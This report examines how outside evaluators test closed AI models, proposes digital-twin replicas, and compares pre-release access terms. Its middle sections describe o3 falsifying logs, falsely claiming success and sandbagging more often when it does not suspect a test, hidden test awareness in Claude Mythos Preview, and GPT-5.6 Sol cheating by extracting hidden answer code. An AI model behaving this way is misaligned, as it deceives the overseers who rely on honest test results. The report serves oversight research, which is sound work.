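# Access limits on proprietary AI models and the use of digital twins for continuing external evaluation

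## What outside evaluators can reach, and what a digital twin of an AI system is

Most of the strongest AI models are proprietary. The company that trains such a model keeps its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, on its own servers. Everyone else uses the model through an application programming interface (API), which takes in text, images or files and returns the model's output. External evaluators are government institutes, non-profits, companies or academic groups that test a model from outside the firm that built it. They often start with the same access as any paying customer, so they can send questions and read answers but cannot look inside the model or keep it from changing. They also may not notice when the company changes something.

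One proposed remedy is a replica called a digital twin. In engineering, this is a virtual counterpart of one particular real system, kept up to date with data from that system and used for tests that engineers would rather not run on the original. A twin of a closed AI model that outsiders could use would address many of their complaints. There is no public sign that anyone has built a twin of a deployed frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) that stays continuously in step with the original and is open to outside evaluators. Various partial replicas do exist, and several are called "digital twins" even though they copy quite different things.

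### One prompt, from request to answer

An evaluator who wants to know whether a commercial model will help write malware sends a request that specifies the model and contains her question. The request can also include a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the question, and descriptions of tools the model may use, such as web search. When she uses the API directly, she writes all of this herself. In the company's chat app, the company writes the system prompt and the app may add stored memories about the user, so her results may reflect instructions she has never read.

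A filter usually checks the request. In Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft cloud service that sells access to OpenAI's models, smaller classification models grade the prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-step severity scale. A prompt that scores too high returns an error, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. With Anthropic's Claude models, a request that a classifier blocks at the start instead produces a normal, successful response with no content, according to the company's *Refusals and fallback*. A code marks the response as a refusal, and a second field normally names a policy area such as "cyber" or "bio". The evaluator learns that a classifier fired and roughly on what subject, but not how close her wording was to the threshold or what the model would have written.

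If the request gets through, current models typically write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. That reasoning is often what an evaluator most wants to read, but she does not get it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide says that reasoning tokens (tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes) are not visible through the API, although customers pay for them. Anthropic returns either a summary of the reasoning or nothing, along with an encrypted copy of the full version, which the customer's software passes back unchanged on later turns. Asking the model to write its reasoning into the answer does not get around this, because Anthropic has a refusal category for that request and bills for the refusal.

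A second filter may then check the answer. On Azure, a flag in the response shows that the filter removed something, and the text is usually missing unless the evaluator was receiving it piece by piece. When the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request complete without filtering and puts an error note in the response. An evaluator who misses that note could record an unfiltered answer as the system's ordinary behaviour.

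Evaluators also need to know which model answered. A customer of Anthropic's API can choose to have blocked requests sent to another Claude model, and the response then includes the name of the model that replied. For about an hour afterwards, later turns of the same conversation can go straight to the substitute without the usual marker of a handover, so the evaluator has to check the model's name on every response. This is manageable if she logs everything, but a spreadsheet of only prompts and answers won't show which model gave each answer.

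### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for what an evaluator can reach come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper borrows three of its four terms from software testing and adds the fourth.

**Black-box access** means that an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. The malware question above is a black-box test, and so is a fixed set of exam questions that the evaluator scores by counting right answers.

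**Grey-box access** adds a partial view of the model's internals. For example, an API might report the probability the model gave to each possible next token. An evaluator searching for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) can then change a few words, check whether a compliant reply has become more likely, keep the change if it has, and repeat. With outputs alone, she would see a series of refusals and could not tell whether her changes were helping.

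**White-box access** means full access to a model's weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (which show how a small change would alter the output), together with the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to the user's views. To check whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently, a black-box evaluator can compare pairs of answers. A white-box evaluator can train a small classifier to identify the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is better evidence that the model will not pander along those lines than any number of sample conversations, though such methods are still imperfect.

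**Outside-the-box access** covers information about the model, including its training data, documentation, deployment settings and the developer's own test results. Evaluators can use it to search the training data for test questions. If the questions are there, a high score may only show that the model remembers the answers. Access to the weights does not provide this information, so an evaluator could have the entire model and still not know what data the developer trained it on.

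Some forms of access fall between these categories. Casper and colleagues use "de facto white-box" for a form of grey-box access close to white-box, in which evaluators can run any procedure they like on the weights but cannot copy them. Closer to black-box access, some commercial APIs have let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, which gives evaluators a limited way to find harmful abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal. OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning, which closed to new customers on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027.

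### The model and the system around it

That prompt passes through a deployed system, which is the model together with its system prompt, filters, tools, memory and serving software. The model writes the response, and the rest of the system handles nearly every other step. Evaluators and journalists often call both the model and the whole system "the model", but what a result means can depend on which one was tested.

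According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the two models share the same specifications, but Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline requests and Mythos 5 does not. Anthropic also describes the current pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, as having the same capabilities, and offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass a verification programme. Testing Mythos gets closer to what the model can do, while testing Fable shows what an ordinary customer can get out of it. A low score on Fable is therefore weak evidence about the model's capabilities.

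The same model can also be part of several deployed systems at once. When classifiers flag a risky cybersecurity request to Claude Opus 5.5, the chat app by default passes it to the older Opus 4.8 and shows a notice. Over the API, the same request gets an empty refusal unless the customer has set up a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that the classifiers review everything the model reads, including files and search results, and that the company is adding "account trust signals" to its safeguards. Two evaluators who send the same prompt from different accounts may therefore be treated differently.

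Casper and colleagues point out that an evaluator with black-box access cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. Labelled refusals help somewhat because they show whether a classifier blocked the exchange or the model itself declined. They do not show whether the model would have been dangerous without the classifier, which is often what the test is meant to find out.

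### Why a result goes out of date

Evaluators' one good defence against changes to a model is the snapshot, a fixed version that usually has a date in its name and on which anyone can repeat an old test. But snapshots do not last long. OpenAI will shut down the April 2025 snapshot of its reasoning model o3 on December 11, 2026, after less than 20 months, and will shut down the original GPT-5 the same day, after 16 months. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, though preview models may get as little as two weeks, and some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page gives users of Claude Opus 4.5 sixty days, from November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027. If someone publishes a surprising finding about one of these models next spring, most other groups will be unable to check it.

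Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of the models it retires, and it acknowledges in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that retirement limits research. Preserved weights make a later rerun possible in principle, but only Anthropic can arrange one.

Parts of the system can also change while the model's name stays the same. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, customers complained that o3 often left out the reasoning summaries they had requested. Staff attributed this to the model's behaviour and rolled back the change responsible, though some customers replied that the problem persisted. A missing summary is easy to spot, but other changes can be harder to notice. Filters change too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* concerns classifiers that the company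 revised after releasing the model. An evaluator who tests a model with web search can also get a different result a week later because the web has changed, even if the company has changed nothing.

A test result describes one configuration on one date, and how far it applies to a later one is a separate empirical question. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) criticize the usual approach to AI risk assessment as "done-once-and-forget" and argue for continuous assessment instead. Their catalogue also introduces the digital twin as a tool for AI safety.

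### Where digital twins come from

The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 from technology planning at NASA, according to the National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024). NASA released the roadmap that defined it, by Shafto and colleagues, in 2010, although its official date is 2012. The roadmap described a detailed probabilistic simulation of a single spacecraft or aircraft, which would combine physical models with sensor readings and the history of the fleet to "mirror the life of its flying twin". NASA now traces the idea further back, to a "living model" of the Apollo mission in the 1960s and to the simulators engineers used to work through the oxygen tank explosion on Apollo 13.

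What sets a twin apart from an ordinary simulation is its link to one particular original. Engineers commonly sort replicas by how data move across that link, in a typology that *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) credits to Kritzinger and colleagues:

- A **digital model** has no automatic link. Someone updates it by hand or not at all.
- A **digital shadow** receives data from the original automatically, and nothing flows back.
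- A **digital twin** has automatic flows in both directions, so that a change in the copy also changes the original.

*Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses a car to illustrate digital models and digital shadows. A computer-aided design drawing of the car is a digital model, and the dashboard display of its speed and mileage is a digital shadow. Software that read the engine's sensors and adjusted the engine in response would be closer to a digital twin.

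People use "digital twin" much more loosely than this. The problem was common enough that a review, *Digital Twin* (2019), tabulated the level of integration that publications claimed against the level they had achieved. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) states that its replica is highly unlikely ever to control the computing systems it represents, for cybersecurity reasons. The paper therefore builds a shadow but still calls it a twin.

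Outside evaluators of AI are in much the same position. No developer is likely to let an outsider's replica automatically alter a live model, so under the strict definition an evaluator can hope for at most a digital shadow. The National Academies' definition is more lenient. It allows the return path to run through a human decision-maker and to be as slow as maintenance between flights. Under that definition, an evaluator who finds a fault in a replica and persuades the developer to fix the deployed system completes the return path.

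For evaluation, the most important flow of information is from the deployed system to the copy. An aircraft's twin is always an approximation because nobody can duplicate an aircraft inside a computer, but a company can copy a model's weights exactly in an afternoon. The obstacles are permission and upkeep. Even with identical weights, a copy that has last month's filters or lacks the tools doesn't match the deployed system, and it drifts further with every update it doesn't receive. The National Academies warn that changes in the original may require continual validation of its twin, meaning repeated checks that the twin still represents the original well enough for its purpose.

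### The responsible-AI digital twin

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has adapted the engineering idea of a digital twin for AI systems. Lu and colleagues in its data science arm reviewed 205 academic and 69 non-academic sources for reusable solutions, which software engineers call patterns. Their paper calls one of these patterns an "ethical digital twin", and the online catalogue calls it a responsible-AI (RAI) digital twin.

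CSIRO's *RAI Digital Twin* entry describes two uses for a digital twin of an AI system. Before the system goes live, developers run the twin in a simulated setting to see how the whole system behaves and to forecast the effect of changes. Once the system is in operation, the twin takes in real-time data, assesses the system's decisions as they are made, and warns the system or the user before a harmful decision takes effect. CSIRO suggests pairing the twin with a switch that turns the AI component off when the twin detects a risk. A twin used during operation would meet even the strict definition of a digital twin, because it receives data and sends warnings back.

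According to the entry, simulation is a cheap way to assess risks and can catch problems before they do harm. But the entry also says that a twin is only as good as its simulation model, which cannot fully represent a changing world, and that running it adds to the cost of running the system itself. The claims about cost are compatible, since a simulated accident is cheaper than a real one even if the simulator is expensive. The limit on quality is more serious because a twin that monitors a live system to stop bad decisions must be accurate in the unusual situations that are hardest to simulate.

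The examples of existing use that CSIRO gives are NVIDIA DRIVE Sim, rfPro and AirSim, which are simulators for self-driving cars or drones, not replicas of a large language model. They mainly copy the world in which a vehicle moves, so that the driving software can run inside that copy.

CSIRO addresses its digital twin pattern to architects and developers, and lists operators and data scientists as the other people it affects. It makes sense that external evaluators are not listed, because running such a twin requires a live feed from the deployed system and a channel back into it, and the operator controls both. An outsider who wants to use the pattern has to find a substitute for the feed or persuade the operator to share it.

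### Four kinds of replica

Replicas proposed or built for outside testing differ in what they copy. A **copy of the real model** runs the developer's own weights somewhere an evaluator can test them. Casper and colleagues suggest using secure rooms on the developer's premises, comparing this to nuclear inspectors visiting a plant. Another option is a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read.

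A **stand-in model** is a different model that evaluators study in place of the closed one, hoping that their findings will carry over. Findings sometimes do carry over. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from ones that researchers had developed on an open model. They also describe a hybrid, in which auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them to be run on the real one.

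The other two kinds copy the model's surroundings rather than its internals. A **simulated platform** reproduces a service such as a social network, with artificial users and a ranking algorithm that chooses what they see. A **replica environment** reproduces the software, data and people that an AI agent acts on, such as an office with email and a customer database. The evaluator can use the real commercial model as the agent by calling it through the ordinary API. The model is then as current as the API, and only the replica environment can become outdated.

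| Kind of replica | What it copies | Who must cooperate | What keeps it current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the real model | The weights; filters, system prompt and tools only if the developer includes them | The developer, and whoever runs the protected hardware or premises | The developer supplies each new version |
| Stand-in model | Nothing directly; evaluators assume that it shares the relevant behaviour | Nobody, if the weights are already public; the developer, if it provides a mock version or runs the finished tests | Evaluators switch to a newer model or retrain the old one |
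| Simulated platform | A service's users, content and ranking rules | Nobody, if public data suffice; the platform or its users, if the simulation needs private records | Fresh data from the platform or its users |
| Replica environment | The software, data and people around an AI agent | Nobody, for an invented workplace; the organisation concerned, for a copy of a real one | Its builders update the software and data; the API supplies the current model |

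## Tests of OpenAI's o3 for covert actions: what prompts and outputs alone would miss

Replicas of closed models are worth building only if ordinary access misses something important. An experiment on OpenAI's reasoning model o3 measured one thing it misses. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, worked with OpenAI to measure how often o3 takes covert actions, such as falsifying a record or misreporting its own work. They also tested whether the rate depends on evaluation awareness, which is the model's recognition that it is being tested.

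### Editing o3's reasoning

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a follow-up to that project, describes several of the test scenarios. In one, the model has to log measurements that exceed a required threshold, and it can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. In another, it gets an impossible software task, and the testers check whether it submits the work with a false claim of success. In a third, the model learns that it will lose some of its abilities if it scores high, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose.

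An outside evaluator could write scenarios like these and run them over the API, but the results are harder to interpret. o3 sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Runs with that remark might contain fewer covert actions because the model behaved better when it suspected a test. They might also contain fewer because the most artificial scenarios happened to give the model the least incentive to act covertly. Comparing runs with and without the remark can't separate the two explanations.

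The researchers therefore edited the reasoning and kept the scenarios the same. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), removing the passages about being in a test in some runs raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such a passage in others lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

The starting rates differ, presumably because the researchers could remove the remark only from runs that contained it and added it to runs that did not. If so, removing the remark raised the first group's rate almost exactly to the second group's starting rate, while adding it lowered the second group's rate about halfway to the first's. Adding it may have had less effect because a sentence someone else writes into the reasoning influences the model less than a conclusion it reached itself. In both experiments, o3 behaved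 worse when its reasoning did not mention a test.

How much this distorts an overall score depends on how often the remark appears. OpenAI found it in 20.6% of alignment-test samples late in o3's capabilities-focused training, up from 2% earlier in that training. If a fifth of runs contain the remark, and the two starting rates above are typical, the measured rate of covert actions is about 22%, compared with an undistorted rate of about 24%. Few evaluators would worry about that difference. If four fifths of runs contain the remark, the measured rate falls to between 15% and 16%, more than a third below the undistorted rate.

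An ordinary API user could not have run this experiment. OpenAI hides o3's full reasoning, so customers cannot identify the runs that contain the remark, or delete a passage and make the model continue from the edited version. The nearest substitute is to add a line to the prompt saying that the situation is, or is not, a test. This is much weaker because the model may not believe the line. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), telling agents that they were in an evaluation did not significantly change their performance.

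### Tests can also make a model look worse

Hsu and Arnesen, who work at OpenAI, compared six models' performance in safety tests with the same models' behaviour in comparable real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that evaluation awareness always improves a model's score, or treat every score as a best case.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a test of whether a coding agent respects warnings it comes across during a task. The real cases used for comparison came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Success rates were between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in the real cases. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

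The model's success depended on its guess about the purpose of the test. It succeeded in 61.3% of runs when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. This makes sense, because a model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction is likely to ignore it. Performance rose substantially when the researchers told the model the correct objective and fell substantially when they told it an incorrect one, so the link is not just a correlation.

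The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the study rules out a simple correction factor. An evaluator with only prompts and outputs does not know whether the model recognized the test, what it inferred the test was about, or whether this raised or lowered its score. The evaluator also lacks the production records that would show the gap between the model's behavior in tests and in real use.

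### Awareness that the model does not put into words

Showing evaluators the chain of thought would help, but less than the o3 result suggests. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published report on how it tested the model, Anthropic describes looking for unspoken awareness of being tested. It used automated audits, in which the model talks to simulated users in invented scenarios. An AI judge first removed transcripts in which the scenario mentioned evaluation or monitoring. The researchers then classified each of the model's replies in the remaining transcripts.

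A turn counted as voiced awareness if the model's reasoning or response explicitly mentioned being in an evaluation. To detect awareness in the model's activations, Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, which converts activations into a short description in ordinary language. The researchers applied it just before each reply and looked for descriptions such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation".

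Apollo Research reports that the model voiced awareness in 0.8% of turns and that the tool detected unvoiced awareness in another 6.5%. Anthropic's total is 7.6%, slightly more than the sum of these, probably because its chart has a separate category for turns that showed both signs. Anthropic could not confidently classify a further 9.4% of turns. It found no unvoiced awareness in 71.3% of separate conversations, so more than a quarter had at least one turn with it.

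In one published example, a simulated shopper on a fictional darknet market tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused twice, and its written reasoning discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation, but the verbaliser described the exchange as a safety evaluation with an increasingly manipulative user. An outsider who read the whole transcript, including the reasoning, would have concluded that the model refused because of those dangers. Concern about proliferation may indeed have caused the refusals, even if the model also recognised the test.

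To check the verbaliser's reliability, Anthropic ran it on 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company, which contained about 2,700 turns. It flagged seven turns, or roughly 0.3%, so it does not flag everything as a test. Anthropic notes that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes conversations, which is what most of the audits contained. A second detector, built by comparing activations on prompts that did and did not mention a test, agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

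Anthropic also tested whether this awareness changed behaviour. Researchers suppressed internal directions associated with being tested or monitored in an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and used random directions as a control. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and the altered model still misbehaved less than two unaltered older Claude models. The experiment supports the o3 finding that awareness of testing can hide bad behaviour, but it does not suggest that Mythos Preview would behave very differently without that awareness.

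Open models show a similar mismatch between internal signals and written text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models and found that, in each one, a simple classifier reading the activations could separate test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers expressed no awareness of being tested, and prompts whose activations looked most test-like were hardly more likely to produce a remark about testing. However, the test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real chats, which also differ in style and subject, so the classifier may partly have detected those differences.

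Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. In the log-falsification scenario, OpenAI found that the share of samples in which o3 reasoned about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% late in capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing such reasoning down. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that Anthropic accidentally trained against Mythos Preview's chain of thought, which may have taught that model to keep its reasoning presentable.

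Newer models appear to recognise tests more often. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored as test-aware in 43% of audit transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 6.5% for Mythos Preview, because they count whole transcripts, and only those where internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, awareness changed those choices, so readers cannot tell whether the published alignment scores make the models look better or worse aligned than they are.

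### What Apollo wants evaluators to have

Apollo Research concludes from the o3 and Mythos Preview results that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. It therefore asks for raw chains of thought, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the model's internal activations. If a developer uses internal steering to make its model less aware of tests, as Anthropic did, outside evaluators should get a version they can steer in the same way. More generally, Apollo thinks external evaluators should have whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that this access is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

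The evidence does not show that a model's awareness of being tested always matters. Most of Mythos Preview's audit turns showed no sign of awareness, and suppressing it had modest effects. The assumption is easier to defend as a working rule for tests of deception, because clean results deserve the least trust when a model is capable of deceiving its evaluators. Apollo, whose business is running such tests, also has a stake in the matter. The request for equal access is still reasonable, because if a developer needed internal tools to interpret its own results, an outsider without them is poorly placed to check those results.

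### Why Casper and colleagues want more than queries

Casper and colleagues made a broader case in 2024, which applies even to a model that never notices a test. They argue that there are far too many possible inputs to search, so evaluators have to guess which ones are relevant and miss failures that lie outside their guesses. The extreme example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Queries can prove that a failure exists by producing one, but no number of good answers can prove that there are none without further assumptions.

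Deeper access improves the search for prompts that produce harmful answers, because an evaluator can use gradients to choose changes to the prompt instead of guessing. This is harder with text than with images, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, but researchers have found workarounds. Evaluators can also alter the model's activations directly, which is called a latent-space attack. Some failures are easier to trigger this way, so testing whether a model withstands such attacks provides better evidence about its worst-case behavior.

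Casper and colleagues concede that black-box attacks can compete with white-box ones on language models, and that some of the best attacks come from people writing prompts by hand. But they argue that the methods find different things. Gradient-based attacks often produce strings of gibberish that an evaluator limited to natural-sounding prompts would probably never find.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can go further than the sycophancy test described earlier. If researchers understand the computation behind a behaviour, they can predict what the model will do across a class of inputs. Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute, because its explanations often do not match how it reached the answer. In 2024 this part of the argument depended largely on what interpretability might later achieve, since thorough analyses covered only simple tasks. Anthropic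 has since used interpretability tools to answer a real audit question about Mythos Preview, although its two detectors agreed only weakly.

Developers train models to withhold dangerous knowledge, but fine-tuning on a small number of examples can almost entirely undo this training. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can find out whether the knowledge is gone or merely suppressed. This matters most if the weights might leak or if the company sells fine-tuning to customers.

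Documentation makes all of this easier and helps evaluators choose what to test. Developers may spend weeks or months finding settings that make fine-tuning work, and evaluators who have their code don't need to repeat that effort. Evaluators can also use the developers' internal test results to decide where to look next. If they learn that the people who rated the model's answers came from a narrow group, they know which biases to test for. If the developer claims to have fixed a flaw, they can compare the old and new weights to see what the fix did.

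### What black-box access does well

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) conclude that every audit needs at least black-box access to the trained model. They argue that access to the training data, training procedure or architecture can reveal bad practice, but the same data, procedure or architecture can produce many models that behave differently. Only access to the trained model gives evidence about the system that people will use.

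They also see advantages in black-box testing. The developer does not have to expose trade secrets or private data. Auditors can try situations that have not yet arisen in real use, and can run the same test on different companies' models or on successive versions of one model, even if the architecture changes. The tests are also cheap enough to repeat continually, which matters a great deal to evaluators who want to follow a model after its release.

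Cen and Alur say that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how an AI system behaves in practice, unlike audits of human recruiters, who can behave better than usual when they know an auditor is watching. That is true of a fixed scoring formula but not of o3, which behaved much as they feared the recruiters would. They do list manipulation of audits as an open problem, though they had companies gaming the test in mind.

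The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they mostly address different questions. Cen and Alur's main example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. They describe an audit as a hypothesis test of whether a system f complies with a rule, where compliance means that some quantity g(f) is zero or less. For a fairness rule, g(f) could be the difference between the rates at which the tool selects two groups of applicants, minus the largest difference the rule allows. An auditor can estimate those rates by submitting applications and counting the results. The law concerns outcomes, not how the tool reaches them, so stronger access may add nothing.

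The same reasoning covers many claims about accuracy, refusal rates or differences between groups of users. Casper and colleagues' case is stronger for worst-case behaviour, dormant abilities, the cause of a failure and whether a repair has worked. Auditors need documents to learn what a model's developers intended or knew, because neither kind of access to the model reveals it. The o3 experiment concerns how often the model acts covertly outside recognisable tests. Ordinary queries may not sample that rate, although Cen and Alur's argument suits many other questions about rates.

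When an audit is treated as a hypothesis test, who gains from secrecy depends on the auditor's starting presumption. If she presumes that a system complies until the evidence shows otherwise, the company has little reason to volunteer information. If she presumes that it does not comply, the company has to supply enough evidence to change her mind. Cen and Alur leave the choice of presumption to the context, but it affects how much access auditors are likely to get without a separate rule requiring it.

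### How much a clean run proves

A small calculation shows what black-box testing can establish when everything goes well. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of prompts of a certain kind. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

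Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

After 1,000 answers without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on no more than about 0.3% of such prompts. For a service that receives a million such prompts a day, that rate would still allow about 3,000 daily failures. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the evaluator needs about 30,000 answers without a failure. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of finding even one failure.

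Thirty thousand queries are affordable for many API tests, but the bound also depends on two assumptions that are harder to satisfy, and adding more queries does not by itself satisfy them. The trials have to be independent, and 30,000 rewordings of a hundred scenarios are not. The prompts also have to come from the same distribution as the use the evaluator cares about. A bound based on ordinary customers' questions does not cover an attacker who searches for the one wording that works, and one based on artificial scenarios may not cover realistic work if the model can tell the two apart.

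Cen and Alur warn that running many audits, or reusing the same data across them, undermines the usual statistical guarantees. A 95% bound can be wrong up to 5% of the time, so over twelve independent monthly audits, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 46%. Whenever the provider changes the model, the evaluator also has to collect her 30,000 answers again or argue that the change made no difference.

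## Testing frontier models before release: what access evaluators received

Most outsiders first test a frontier model after its launch, through the same API as everyone else. A small group of non-profits, companies and government institutes gets access before launch, sometimes to more than the API offers, such as the raw chain of thought or a version without safeguards. The developer sets the terms of this early access, which vary a lot from one release to the next.

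The length of access can matter as much as its depth, because an evaluator with five working days can run automated tests and not much else. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by UK AISI, the British government's testing body (now the AI Security Institute), describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. If they turn up something worrying, the institute spends another week or two looking manually for better ways to draw out the model's abilities and devising new attacks. The deepest tier can take several weeks. Experts carry out full red-teaming, probing the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and the institute sometimes studies whether people do a task better with the model's help.

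### Terms for seven releases

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, collected most of the terms below, largely from the companies' survey answers. Its entries give the deepest access and longest window any outside evaluator received, so others may have had less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the window for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-5.6 Sol row comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. A "helpful-only" model is one that answers any request, even a harmful one. A dash means no information.

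| Release | Model access | Safeguards | Longest window | Query limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Black-box, through the API | Filters disabled | Over 3 weeks, at most 5 | Higher than the public's, but capped | Google's staff wrote the reports |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | API access to pre-release snapshots | – | Under a week for Apollo Research and UK AISI | – | After company review and possible redaction |
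| GPT-5 (2025) | API access to early checkpoints and launch candidates | On, off, or helpful-only | Over 2 weeks, at most 3 | – | Free for independent tests of the released model; otherwise OpenAI must approve |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Helpful-only or base model through an API | Off | Over 5 weeks | Higher than the public's, but capped | After company review and possible redaction |
| GLM-4.6 (2025) | Helpful-only or base model through an API | Off | – | None | No approval needed after release |
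| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026), tested by METR | API access with raw chain of thought | Final version and a "railfree" one | – | – | OpenAI must approve |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), tested by UK AISI | Tested before release | – | – | – | – |

Some of these answers are hard to check. Neither xAI, which reported the longest window (for Grok 4), nor Google named its evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's entry on outside testing is "Not Mentioned" for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

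Even a well-documented access period can be ambiguous. OpenAI told the Institute that the longest continuous access to GPT-5 lasted two to three weeks, but METR reports receiving access four weeks before release. Both could be true if METR's access had gaps. OpenAI also said that outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished only after it had deployed the model widely among its own staff, so the complete results could not inform that decision.

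OpenAI gave METR fairly generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol. It supplied the final model and a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), let METR read the raw chain of thought, and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Even with this access, METR had trouble with the measurement because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

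METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

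### Who controls what evaluators publish

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account of the evaluation before publication. METR understood that the teams would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

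The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require testers to get written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. An early checkpoint or a helpful-only version may never be released, so findings about it can stay confidential after the launch. One excerpt ends confidentiality after two years for most information, except trade secrets, but the model may no longer be available by then.

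OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result, which removes one conflict of interest. But an evaluator who wants to test the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

By late 2026, access could also depend on the evaluator's country. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic told the UK institute that no organisation outside the United States had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 when it launched on 1 September. It was the first Anthropic model that the institute did not get to test before release. The American evaluator METR did test the sister model, Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says METR's findings are consistent with its own view that the risk from automated AI research is low.

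The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release. But later in September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 with the institute until US authorities had tested them. ITPro attributes this to Politico's unnamed sources, and neither company had confirmed it when the article appeared. If the report is right, even a government institute with long-standing arrangements can have its access delayed for reasons unrelated to its competence.

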